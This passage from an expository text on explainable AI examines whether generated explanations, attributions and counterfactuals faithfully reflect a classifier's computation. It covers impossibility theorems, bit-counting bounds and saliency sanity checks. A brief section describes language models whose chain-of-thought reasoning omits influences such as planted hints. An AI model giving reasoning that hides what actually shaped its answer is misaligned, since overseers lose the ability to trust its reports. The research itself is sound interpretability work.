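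A description such as "a large bird with a white neck and black back" fits both a western grebe and a Laysan albatross. Hendricks and colleagues therefore sampled sentences from the generator during training, gave them to a separate text classifier, and rewarded the generator according to the probability that this classifier assigned to the correct species. This encourages the generator to mention the grebe's red eye. The generator learns how the species differ, which may not be how the image classifier tells them apart. Hendricks and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing introspection, which would cite a filter with a high activation, from justification, which relates visible evidence to the output. They chose justification because they considered it more useful to non-experts.

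*e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human-written explanations of why one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers received each pair of sentences with the correct label, highlighted the words they considered essential, and then wrote a reason. For instance, if a man leans over a pickup truck, it follows that he is touching a truck, because leaning over it implies touching it. The workers were explaining the relation between the two sentences, and no classifier was involved.

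The usual training loss for such a generator is the negative log-probability of the human-written explanation, given the input x and the label y:

L = − Σ log p(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, x, y)

where eₜ is the t-th word of the explanation and the sum runs over all its words. If the generator gave the human's next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. Training lowers the loss by making the human's words more probable.

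The classifier's computation does not appear in this formula. The two loan models described earlier, one using income from tax returns and the other using income from bank statements, make identical predictions for every past applicant. A generator trained on those applicants' records, decisions and letters would therefore have the same loss whichever model the lender ran. The lender would get the same generator for either model, even though their decision boundaries differ. In Camburu and colleagues' training, y is the correct label, and the classifier's prediction replaces it only at test time.

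Their generator, like the bird generator, receives the classifier's internal features, so it has some information about the computation. But the loss rewards using that information only where it helps predict what a person wrote. This matters when the classifier relies on something no person would mention. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that read only the second sentence of each pair still predicted 67% of the labels, because words such as "sleeping" occur mostly in contradictions. No crowd worker would give "the sentence contains the word 'sleeping'" as a reason, so a generator that imitated crowd workers perfectly would never reveal this shortcut.

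In *WeNLEX*, Rio-Torto, Cardoso and Teixeira (2026) make the same objection about chest X-rays, that supervised training assumes the model reasons as the annotators do. The assumption fails most obviously when the classifier is wrong. Annotators would have to write reasons for wrong diagnoses, and every classifier makes different mistakes.

Camburu and colleagues added an explanation generator to their classifier, and its accuracy hardly changed (83.96% with the generator, 84.01% without). They graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand. Among the 80 pairs that the classifier labeled correctly, 34.68% of the explanations were correct, meaning that they gave a valid reason for the label. A perfect score would have shown that the generator understood the sentences, but not what information the classifier had used.

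### Rationalizing an agent's actions

Some designers openly accept that an explanation may not match how the system made its decision. In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) worked with a program that plays the arcade game *Frogger*. They define rationalization as explaining behavior as if a human had performed it, and write that the result "need not accurately reflect the true decision-making process". They argue that people often can't report why they acted either, and that listeners still get some insight from the reasons people make up.

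Ehsan and colleagues had twelve people play the game while thinking aloud, which yielded 225 actions, each with a spoken reason. They turned these into a grammar, a set of rules for which kind of remark fits which situation, and used it to generate a larger training set. They then trained a translation network on this set to convert the position before a move, the move, and the position after it into a sentence.

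A faithful account of a program trained by reinforcement learning might be that the chosen move had the highest estimated future reward. The translator does not receive those estimates, so it would produce the same sentence for any program that made the same move in the same position, even one that chose at random. On three game maps, between 69% and 80% of the sentences matched the right rule of the grammar, compared with at most 20% when always using the most common rule. The translator had learned what players say in a given situation. Ehsan and colleagues chose *Frogger* partly because such programs do not learn to play it as humans do, so a player's reasons are unlikely to be the program's. They add that rationalizations may need to be supplemented when someone needs a deeper or more accurate explanation.

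### Explanations after and before the answer

A large language model needs no separate generator, because a user can ask it both to classify something and to explain the result. It writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on everything already written. The answer can therefore influence the explanation only if it comes first, and vice versa.

If the model answers first, it produces the answer from the question alone, then the explanation from the question and the answer. The explanation therefore cannot have influenced the answer. It may still be accurate, since the same network processed the question and can process it again. But if the user had changed the answer from "refuse" to "approve" before asking why, the model might well have defended "approve" just as fluently.

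If the model first reasons in a chain of thought, it has both the question and the reasoning as input when it writes its answer, so the reasoning can influence the answer. But the model may still compute the answer directly from the question, without using the reasoning. Or the reasoning may influence the answer but omit something that shaped it, such as a hint in the question. Researchers test for both problems by editing the reasoning or planting hints and checking the answer.

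Before prompting became common, Camburu and colleagues tried both answering first and explaining first. In their explain-first version, one network writes an explanation and a second predicts the label from that explanation alone. Accuracy was 81.71%, down from 83.96% in the answer-first version, but the share of correct explanations rose from 34.68% to 64.27%. The order does not account for all of this improvement, because the explain-first network was tuned for its explanations and the answer-first network for its labels. The best explain-first version also used an attention mechanism, and without it the share was 49.8%.

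Camburu and colleagues conclude that a correct label from the explain-first version is more likely to rest on the right reasons, which is plausible because the second network sees only the explanation. However, the wording of an explanation can reveal the label regardless of its content. For example, if every loan refusal included the word "unfortunately", a program could identify refusals from that word alone. In the raw data, workers often used "just because … doesn't mean …" for neutral pairs and "… implies …" for entailment. Camburu and colleagues had the most formulaic of these explanations rewritten, but a network given only a human-written explanation could still identify the label 96.83% of the time.

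*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts a language model's explanation of its own answer as faithful if the explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions (simulatability, as defined earlier). This test doesn't depend on whether the explanation came before or after the answer, so an explanation written afterward can pass without having influenced the answer. That may be enough for a user who wants to predict the model's answers, but it doesn't establish what computation took place.

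### Putting attributions into words

A designer can compute a feature attribution and then turn it into sentences, instead of asking a generator for reasons. In *Saliency Map Verbalization*, Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2022) did this for classifiers of film reviews and news articles, starting from integrated gradients for each word, and compared two ways of writing the text.

The template method searches for single words and short phrases with high scores and inserts them into prewritten sentences. It cannot introduce a word that isn't in the input. Feldhus and colleagues call it faithful by design, meaning faithful to the attribution, not necessarily to the classifier. To measure how much the explanation leaves out, they compute coverage, the share of the total attribution that belongs to the words mentioned. In the loan example, a sentence that mentions only income has a coverage of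 1.2 / 1.6, or 75%.

For the rewriting method, Feldhus and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, the input with each word's score in brackets, as in "definitely (0.75) a (0.14) girl (-0.31) movie (0.15)", and asked it to describe what had mattered. In 90% of the texts about news articles and 47.5% of those about film reviews, GPT-3.5 added associations that no template contains, such as what a group of words has to do with business or positive emotions. People found such texts easier to understand than colored highlights.

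The rewriting also introduced errors. GPT-3.5 described "group" and "growth" as important in one news article, although they were among the words with the lowest scores. In a film review, it replaced "good premise" with "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly for all the news articles but for only 72.5% of the film reviews, where a negative score was easy to confuse with a negative review. A program can catch some of these errors by checking that every quoted word occurs in the input and has a high score. An added association is much harder to check automatically because the attribution contains nothing to compare it with.

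Attributions can also replace human text as the training target. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025), an attribution method picks the most influential word in an input, and a program builds an explanation around that word. Language models then learn to produce such explanations of their own answers. The paper calls the targets "pseudo-faithful" because fully faithful ones are unavailable. Unlike human-written explanations, these targets depend on the model, but they also inherit the attribution method's weaknesses. For the applicant with a guarantor and collateral, for example, an explanation built from Shapley values would be the same under the AND rule and the OR rule.

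### Generators trained to track a particular classifier

Several recent systems use the classifier to train the explanation generator. WeNLEX, the system for chest X-rays, converts each generated explanation back into an image and runs the classifier on that image. One part of the loss compares the classifier's internal features for the original X-ray with those for the reconstructed images, averaged over all the explanations for that X-ray. Another part compares the classifier's predictions for the same images, so the target is the classifier's own output, even when it is wrong. A further term keeps the text readable by training the explanations, as a group, to resemble examples written by clinicians, and five examples per diagnosis are enough for this.

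This loss penalizes an explanation that omits information the classifier's decision depends on, but it does little to penalize added details that don't affect the decision. Suppose a program reconstructed the applicant's data from the loan letter and produced a low income and three weeks in the job. The classifier would refuse that applicant too, so the false reason about employment would not increase the loss.

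*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) proposes FaithTrace, a system that scores an explanation by how strongly its content influences the prediction inside the classifier. A reason that the classifier does not use should score close to zero. The score can only be as good as the method for locating a sentence's meaning among the classifier's internal features.

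The most elaborate of these systems is CAuSE, which Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025), in *CAuSE*, designed for classifiers that combine images and text. Such a classifier has an encoder, which turns the input into a vector of activations, and a head, which turns the vector into a class. The generator, a small GPT-2 language model, receives the encoder's vector as its starting point, much as activation verbalizers do. Its training combines four terms:

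1. The usual loss on written explanations. These come from people for two of the datasets and from GPT-4o, with human editing, for a collection of hateful memes.
2. A matching loss. An added network compresses the generator's word scores into a vector, and a copy of the classifier's head has to predict the original classifier's output from it.
3. An intervention loss. The training program takes the activations of a random 20% of the neurons in each head while it processes one input, inserts them while the head processes another input, and requires the two heads to give the same output.
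4. A penalty on differences between the weights of the two heads.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also present a theorem that the complete explainer responds to interventions as the classifier does. The proof requires the language model and the added network together to reproduce the encoder's vector exactly. The researchers derive this only for an idealized case with two neurons. The theorem also covers the copied head and the compressing network, which are needed only for training, whereas the user receives only the text. The compressing network sums the word scores over all positions, which discards word order, so the scores can encode the right class whatever reason the sentence gives.

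CAuSE measures faithfulness on ordinary inputs by how often the explainer and the classifier agree on the class, summarized as an F1 score. For a second measure, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues change the encoder's vector so that the classifier switches class, then make the same comparison. They combine this agreement with the share of cases in which the generator produces a recognizable class.

On the hateful memes, with a classifier built on the image-and-text model CLIP, CAuSE scored 99.3% on ordinary agreement. A generator trained only on the written explanations scored 99.0%, so the three terms meant to make CAuSE faithful barely affected this score. On the combined measure, CAuSE scored 52.7 and the simpler generator 18.2, mostly because CAuSE named a recognizable class in 50% of cases and the simpler generator did so in 10%. Across four classifiers and three datasets, CAuSE had the best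 combined score in 10 of 12 comparisons.

Neither measure is enough to establish faithfulness, because both concern only the class. The invented loan letter opens with the refusal, so it would agree with the classifier every time. Poché and colleagues found the same weakness in simulatability tests. In Bandyopadhyay and colleagues' own error analysis, CAuSE gave the right class, "offensive", for an antisemitic meme, but the reason it gave was that the meme promotes negative stereotypes about Muslims. The generator trained only on written explanations produced the identical reason, which suggests that the reason came from the training texts.

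In another example, the explanation may have correctly identified what the classifier relied on. Asked whether a picture shows a storm, the classifier answered yes, and CAuSE generated the explanation "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the classifier may be relying on a superficial shortcut. Showing the classifier the same scene in color could confirm this, whereas the match between its "yes" and the explanation's "yes" cannot.

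One test of the reasons themselves used a language model as the judge. The model received the LIME attributions for one of the classifiers and ranked three generators' texts by how well they reflected the attributions and the prediction. A score of 1 means a text did no better or worse than the others. CAuSE scored between 1.01 and 1.15 on the three datasets, and the generator trained only on written explanations scored between 0.87 and 0.98. This is modest evidence in CAuSE's favor, and it depends on the reliability of both LIME and the judge.

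### What text can add to a list of numbers

Tying text to a classifier is worth the effort because sentences, unlike a list of contributions, can refer to concepts that are not input features. For example, "the whole picture has a brown tint" would explain the "retro" label on a sepia photograph, but LIME's list of image patches could not.

Written explanations are also selective. If each of the 300 words in a film review has a score, a writer can mention only the two phrases that account for most of the total. A chart can do this too, but a sentence can also explain why the phrases belong together. WeNLEX's developers trained a version for patients by replacing the clinicians' examples with simpler ones, so the wording can depend on the reader as well as the model.

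Readers often want an explanation that contrasts one case with another. The bird generator mentions a red eye because it separates a grebe from an albatross. In the loan example, suppose a neighbor has the same low income as the refused applicant but a debt one standard deviation below average. Her log-odds are 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.8 = 0.1, and the lender approves her. If the analyst compares the refused applicant with this neighbor instead of the average applicant, the whole difference of 1.2 comes from debt. An analyst can compute both comparisons, but somebody has to recognize which one the applicant is asking about and can then state it in a sentence.

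Any context in an explanation comes from outside the classifier. When GPT-3.5 rewrote attributions, its output sometimes included a comment that the prediction looked wrong. Such comments appeared for 55% of the wrong predictions about film reviews, 23% of those about news articles, and almost none of the correct ones. They can help a reader decide whether to rely on the classifier, provided the text makes clear that they do not come from the attribution.

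A conversational system can also answer follow-up questions. The refused applicant might ask, "Would you have approved me with an average income and the same debt?" A well-built system would turn the question into a query with z1 = 0 and z2 = 0.5, obtain log-odds of 0.1, and reply that the lender would have narrowly approved the loan. A generator trained only on old letters could reply just as fluently that the applicant should first spend longer in the job.

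## What can be proved about each kind of explanation

One query to the loan model showed whether an average income would have changed the refusal. A reader who has only an explanation must infer such answers from it, and a mathematical proof can show when that is impossible. If two classifiers receive the same explanation but differ in the respect the reader cares about, even an expert cannot tell from the explanation which of them made the decision.

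### The impossibility theorem for attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues treat interpreting an attribution as a hypothesis test. The analyst has two hypotheses about the model near one input, for example that a small increase in a feature raises the output, or that it lowers the output. A test uses the attribution to choose between them. Its specificity is the probability that it accepts the first hypothesis when the first is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it accepts the second when the second is true. Each probability is the worst case over all models that fit the true hypothesis. Guessing "lowers" with probability q, without using the attribution, gives a sensitivity of q and a specificity of 1 − q, which add up to 1.

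The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Completeness here means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline, which is a variation on the usual definition for integrated gradients. Linearity means that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.

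The result also requires the class of possible models to be rich enough for a model to behave one way near the input and quite differently further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The baseline must include inputs outside the neighborhood the question is about. Under these conditions, sensitivity and specificity cannot add up to more than 1, so the attribution is not guaranteed to do better than guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues published the result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024.

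A model with a single feature x is enough to show why. The input is x = 0, and the baseline is split equally between x = −1 and x = 1. Because x is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal the output at 0 minus the average output over the baseline.

| Model | Output at 0 | Baseline average | Attribution | Slope at 0 | Output at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin(πx) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.14 | 0.31 |
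| −sin(πx) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −3.14 | −0.31 |
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 − x² + 0.5·sin(πx) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.57 | 1.14 |
| 1 − x² − 0.5·sin(πx) | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1.57 | 0.84 |

The first model rises at 0 and the second falls, but both have an attribution of 0, so any test has the same probability q of returning "lowers" for each. It is therefore right about the falling model with probability q and about the rising one with probability 1 − q, just like the person who guesses. The last two rows show that the problem also occurs with nonzero attributions. In the last model, a small increase in x lowers the output, even though the attribution of 1 looks like strong evidence that x raises it.

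The same construction works for any behavior near the input. One can fix the function there and adjust it farther away until the baseline average gives the desired attribution. With several features, one can use a sum of one-feature functions. SHAP and integrated gradients then attribute to each feature the contribution of its own function, so the one-feature argument applies to every feature.

Bilodeau and colleagues draw consequences for two common uses of attributions, recourse and finding spurious features. In recourse, a person wants to know which way to change a feature to get a better result. The right direction is opposite for the first two models, even though their attributions are the same. Spurious features are ones a model ought to ignore. Suppose x is the brightness of a marker that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. A developer who sees an attribution of 0 might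 conclude that the classifier ignores the marker. That would be right for the model that always returns 0 but wrong for both sine functions.

This result generalizes the earlier example of the guarantor and the collateral, where the AND and OR rules had the same Shapley values but gave different outcomes when the guarantor withdrew. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that SHAP does no better than guessing for some neural networks, but not how often this happens with networks that people actually train.

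Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets and report the results as ROC curves, without a summary figure such as the area under each curve. An ROC curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false alarm rate (1 minus the specificity) as the analyst varies how large an attribution must be to count as a "yes". Guessing produces the diagonal, where sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, so the plots use the same measure as the theorem. But a curve measured on a dataset averages over cases, so a method could do well on average while failing badly on some models. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once somebody has stated the question concretely, evaluating the model many times can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

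### Linear models, gradients and repeated queries

The theorem does not apply to linear models, because a linear model's coefficients are the same near the input as everywhere else. In the loan model, income contributes 1.2·z1 to the log-odds relative to the average applicant. Dividing the refused applicant's contribution of −1.2 by z1 = −1 gives the coefficient, which determines how any change in income affects the log-odds. This fails only for an applicant with exactly average income, because income then contributes 0 whatever its coefficient is.

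Linear models have their own difficulties when inputs are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete under collinearity, the condition in which some inputs nearly determine others. The proof assumes only the Rashomon property, which means that several models perform about equally well while using the features differently. The two loan models, one reading income from tax returns and the other from bank statements, have this property. A faithful ranking puts tax returns first for one model and bank statements first for the other, so it is unstable if retraining can turn one model into the other. A ranking that stays the same must either be wrong about one of the models or leave the two features tied, which makes it incomplete.

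A correct attribution for a linear model can also mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose repayment depends on true income, but the model's inputs are x1, which is true income plus a recording error, and x2, which is only that error. The best model computes x1 − x2, so x2 gets a weight of −1 although on its own it has no statistical relation to repayment. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that gradients, LIME, Shapley values, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all give suppressors some importance, and treats this as a flaw. But these attributions are correct about what the model uses, since changing x2 changes the output. It would be wrong to conclude from them that people with large recording errors are worse borrowers.

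Gradients fall outside the theorem for a different reason: they are not complete. At x = 0 the gradient is π for the first sine function and −π for the second, so one gradient is enough to tell them apart. An auditor who cannot obtain gradients can query the model at −0.1 and 0.1. The first function returns −0.31 and 0.31, and the second returns 0.31 and −0.31.

Both approaches describe only the effects of small changes. For example, sin(πx) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. A person who followed the gradient at x = 0 and raised x by 1 would gain nothing. The size of the change therefore has to be specified before either the gradient or a pair of queries can show whether it helps.

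Once the question is stated, repeated queries require no assumptions about the shape of the model. Suppose a lender claims that practically no applicant in a certain range of incomes and debts would be approved. An auditor can draw 300 applicants at random from that range and submit them. If at least 1% of the range led to approval, the chance of seeing no approvals would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a guarantee for repeated queries and give an example with 20,000 evaluations. A computer can evaluate the loan formula that many times in a moment, but 20,000 calls to a large commercial model might cost the auditor a lot.

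### How much an explanation narrows down the model

A later and broader result limits how informative gradients can be. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how far an explanation narrows down the set of models that could have produced a decision. They start with a class of functions that the analyst considers possible and keep those that give the observed output at the input. The explanation is trivial if all of the remaining functions would also receive it.

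An explanation is informative only if it lowers the Rademacher complexity of the set of functions the classifier could be, which measures how well functions in the set can fit random labels of +1 and −1 at n randomly drawn points. Removing a few functions is not enough, because a set that can still fit random labels as well as before allows practically any behavior at other inputs.

In the loan example, suppose the analyst knows that the model is a linear formula but doesn't know its two weights or its constant. Infinitely many linear formulas give the output of −1.1. The gradient (1.2, −0.8) narrows them to one, because it gives both weights, and the constant must then be 0.5 to produce −1.1. Now suppose the analyst knows only that the model stays very close to *some* linear formula. Adding 0.001·sin(10,000·z1) changes the log-odds by at most 0.001 but changes the slope by up to 10. The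 gradient at one point might therefore describe only a tiny ripple, and Günther and colleagues prove that the gradient is not informative for this class of models.

This is perhaps unsurprising, since a gradient depends only on an arbitrarily small neighborhood of the input. SHAP averages the model's outputs over much of the input space, but it does no better if the possible models are decision trees of any depth. The SHAP values at an input depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep enough tree can fit any finite sample with leaves small enough to avoid all those inputs, while leaving the average free to take the required value. The result holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution at the input exactly, but the analyst cannot reliably infer anything about other inputs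 from those contributions.

These explanations become informative when the class of possible models is restricted. SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth, provided n is large enough, and gradients are informative for functions whose slopes are bounded and cannot change too fast. Günther and colleagues conjecture that, in general, a model must already be simple if it has a useful explanation of this kind for every input. They prove this for several common methods. If it holds generally, it supports Rudin's case for models that need no separate explanation.

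The other remedy is to make the explanation cover a region. The lender could state that the model refuses everyone with z1 below −0.5 and z2 above 0. This is true of the loan model, since the log-odds for all these people are below −0.1, and the refused applicant is one of them. Günther and colleagues show that a rule with no exceptions is informative for any class of models, but a rule with even a few exceptions is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, because such a tree can fit the exceptions into a very small part of the region.

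Counterfactuals divide similarly into strong and weak. A strong counterfactual is the nearest input with a different decision, so every closer input gets the same decision as the original. For the refused applicant, the distance of 0.76 computed earlier means that the model also refuses everyone closer than 0.76 to that applicant. A weak counterfactual is any input with a different decision, not necessarily the nearest. Strong counterfactuals are informative even for all continuous functions, but weak ones are not. According to Günther and colleagues, practical search programs return weak counterfactuals.

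Better software may not close this gap. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026), in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, survey results on the complexity of generating these explanations and find that in many cases it is computationally hard. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, even approximate solutions are hard to find. For a linear model, the nearest point can be calculated in one line of arithmetic, so the guarantee is again easy to obtain when the model is simple.

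Günther and colleagues call current local explanations "meaningless" unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. That is too strong for counterfactuals. The refused applicant who learns that they would have been approved with an average income and the same debt knows something true and useful, even if nothing follows about anybody else. Rademacher complexity measures what a reader can infer about *other* inputs, and not every reader needs that. Günther and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that it is hardly possible to assess explanations in isolation from one another in a formal framework. Their case against attributions is stronger, because a reader can do little with "income contributed −1.2" except draw conclusions about what would happen with a different income.

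### Text written from the input and the label

A similar limit applies to generated text. The argument does not come from a published theorem, but it is short enough to check directly. If all a generator receives about a classifier is its label y for an input x, then it receives the same information for any two classifiers that assign y to x. It therefore writes the same text for both, or draws from the same distribution of texts if it chooses words at random. A reader of that text can only guess at any property on which the two classifiers differ. As with attributions, the sensitivity and specificity of those guesses cannot add up to more than 1.

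Suppose a second lender considers only length of employment and refuses anyone with less than a year in the job. Both lenders refuse the applicant with z1 = −1, z2 = 0.5 and three weeks in the job. Given that applicant and the word "refused", the letter generator writes about low income and short employment for both lenders. The clause about income is true only of the first lender, and the clause about employment is true only of the second. Improving the generator's fluency or general knowledge cannot make both clauses true of both lenders.

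This limit is stricter than the one on attributions because it does not require a rich class of models. It holds even for linear models, where an attribution can recover the coefficients. Günther and colleagues would call the letter trivial, because every model that gives the same output at x would receive the same letter. Their examples of trivial explanations are one that its provider invents and one that only repeats the prediction. The attribution of 0 for the sine functions is slightly more informative, because it rules out the model x², which also returns 0 at x = 0 but has an attribution of −1.

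If nearly every lender's model penalizes low income, a generated letter that gives low income as the reason for a denial will nearly always be right. But it will be right because of what the generator learned about lenders in general, and it would be just as convincing if the lender's model ignored income.

Training can give a generator information about a particular classifier. A generator trained on one lender's decisions may mention income more often because that lender's refusals follow income. The argument then covers only classifiers that also agree on every training example, as the two loan models with duplicate income records do. The argument does not apply when the generator receives the classifier's internal features, as it did in Camburu and colleagues' work, because the text can then depend on the classifier's computation.

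For the same reason, the argument does not apply to a language model that explains its own answer. The same network produces the answer and writes the text, so two models that agree on the applicant can write different explanations. But access to a computation does not ensure that the text uses it. A programmer could put the loan formula and the letter generator into one program, which decides with the formula and then passes the applicant's data and the decision to the generator. This program explains its own decisions, but its letters are just as unreliable as before. If the programmer instead combined the formula with a template that prints the formula's two contributions, the program would report them correctly every time.

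Both programs have complete access to the computation, so access does not distinguish them. No general proof is therefore possible in either direction for self-explaining models as a group, and researchers have to test each one. It is also unclear what a correct report would contain. Sun asks whether a language model has a single "thinking route" that an explanation could recover, or whether any explanation can capture only part of a computation spread across the network. In the second case, an explanation could accurately describe part of the computation and still omit most of what determined the answer.

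### The length of a complete explanation

Another limit comes from counting, and it applies equally to statistical accounts and natural-language explanations. A classifier that takes n yes-or-no inputs and returns one of two classes can receive 2ⁿ combinations of inputs. It can assign either class to each combination, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different classifiers. With two inputs, there are 4 combinations and 16 classifiers, including the AND and OR rules. With five inputs, there are more than 4 billion classifiers.

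An explanation that identifies a classifier exactly must be different for every classifier. There are 2^(2ⁿ) classifiers that assign one of two labels to inputs with n binary features. Each bit can at most halve the number of candidates, so identifying one takes 2ⁿ bits in the worst case. For n = 20 that is 1,048,576 bits. A list of 20 attributions stored at 32 bits each has 640. A 500-word page has roughly 3,000 characters, or at most 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, and English uses only a small fraction of the possible combinations. A cleverer code would not help with most classifiers, because there are too few short strings. Fewer than one classifier in 500 can have a description 10 or more bits shorter than 2ⁿ.

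The classifiers that people use are not drawn at random from this enormous collection, and some have short descriptions. The AND rule for 20 inputs fits into a sentence, "approve only if all twenty are yes". Describing the loan model takes three numbers and a threshold. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* gives an intermediate example, a perceptron (the simplest neural network, a weighted sum with a cutoff) with seven yes-or-no inputs. Its seven weights and one constant take 3 bits each, or 24 bits in total, while an arbitrary classifier on seven inputs would need 2⁷ = 128. The perceptron needs fewer bits because it can represent only some classifiers, at most about 17 million of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ on seven inputs.

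Large networks appear to be biased towards simple functions even when their design permits complicated ones. The usual measure of simplicity here is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces an object. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that learn yes-or-no functions. Complicated functions vastly outnumber simple ones, but the networks' bias towards simple ones exactly counteracted this. They attribute the networks' success to this bias together with the structure of real data.

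A trained network may have a far shorter description than a count of all classifiers would suggest, and its parameters already provide one. At 32 bits each, ResNet's 50 million parameters take 1.6 billion bits, which is a tiny fraction of the number of possible pictures. But a description of 1.6 billion bits is no use to a human reader, and no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given function. Even if someone found that program, it could be very hard to understand.

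Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a lower bound that takes the structure of the task into account. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can compute the model's output probabilities from it, to any precision, for every input. It may consist of numbers, text or anything else that fits into a string. Leaving out terms of logarithmic size or smaller, they show that

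length of explanation + average log-perplexity ≥ average complexity of the correct output given the input

Log-perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts the correct outputs, in extra bits needed to correct its predictions. The complexity on the right is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. A completely faithful explanation can stand in for the model, so the explanation and the correction bits together yield the correct output and cannot be much shorter than that program. If the task is complex and the model performs well, the explanation must be long, and a person cannot read or remember a very long explanation.

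This bound is informative for systems that write text or generate pictures, where the correct output may be long and complicated. It adds almost nothing for a two-class classifier, because the correct output is a single bit. A very short program can print that bit, so the right-hand side of the bound is never more than a small constant. The relevant result for the lender is the counting argument.

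Suzuki and Wang conclude that developers should stop trying to explain a large system completely and instead explain the parts that matter for its use. This is consistent with the counting argument, since many of the questions people ask have short answers. For example, however complicated the model is, it takes only one bit to answer whether an extra $20,000 of income would have led to approval. But someone has to decide which parts matter, and a lender that decides alone can leave out the dependence that an applicant would want to contest.

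## Experiments that check one kind of explanation against the model

Researchers have to run experiments to find out how often explanations fail. They change something, such as the network's weights or a sentence in the prompt, and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

### Randomizing the weights

A network's weights hold what it has learned, so an explanation that stays the same when the weights are replaced with random numbers cannot describe what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used this idea to test saliency maps, images that show how much each pixel mattered to a classification. They randomized image classifiers layer by layer, from the output back to the input, recomputed the map at each stage and measured how similar it was to the original.

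The loan model's attributions pass a small version of this test. Suppose the random weights are 0.4 for income and −2.6 for debt, and the constant stays at 0.5. The refused applicant's log-odds become −1.2, so the decision is still a refusal, but income now contributes −0.4 and debt −1.3. The letter generator fails the test because it receives the same applicant and decision and so writes the same letter.

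In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments, plain gradient maps changed as the weights changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to 0 at each ReLU, did not change, no matter how much of the network was random. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training data with more than 95% accuracy but did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten 0, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit. Its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a classifier or training data. Outlines often coincide with the object in a photograph, so such a map can look convincing without depending on the classifier.

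With integrated gradients, a bird's shape remained visible in the map after several blocks of layers had their learned weights replaced with random ones, and the ranking of pixels by absolute contribution stayed similar. But the signs of the contributions changed, and the correlation between the signed rankings dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. A person looking at the map would have missed this change, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, which keeps the image visible whatever the gradients are.

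The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it with images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its map for a random network looked different, so it passed this version, as did the plain gradient. When an image contains only one object, a map has little else to highlight, which may explain part of the earlier failure. Guided backpropagation can therefore be useful, but a map of a single centered object is weak evidence about what the classifier learned.

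### Dead salmons

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to emotion. It tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a harder version of the same problem.

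The paper demonstrates the easy form with BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It compares BERT's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews with the sentiment of each. Several components of the activations correlate with sentiment at the usual 5% threshold, although this network has learned nothing. The paper acknowledges that correcting for the number of tests should remove these findings. But a probe trained on the same random activations also predicts sentiment better than chance, and the correction does not remove that result. This is probably because a random network still turns different words into different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with words like "awful".

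The proposed remedy is to compare the real network with random ones instead of with guessing. The analyst computes a score for the explanation, such as the probe's accuracy, first on the real network and then on B randomized copies:

p = (1 + number of randomized copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 randomized copies match the real network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

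With 1,000 sentences and 100 randomized copies of BERT, probes on every layer of the trained model predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the randomized copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it comes directly from the words. The test can also confirm a finding, as it did for Pythia-160m, a small language model. A linear probe on its initial word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of named places. After those vectors passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, and the trained model's final layers scored significantly higher than the random ones. The model had therefore learned something about geography, though less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

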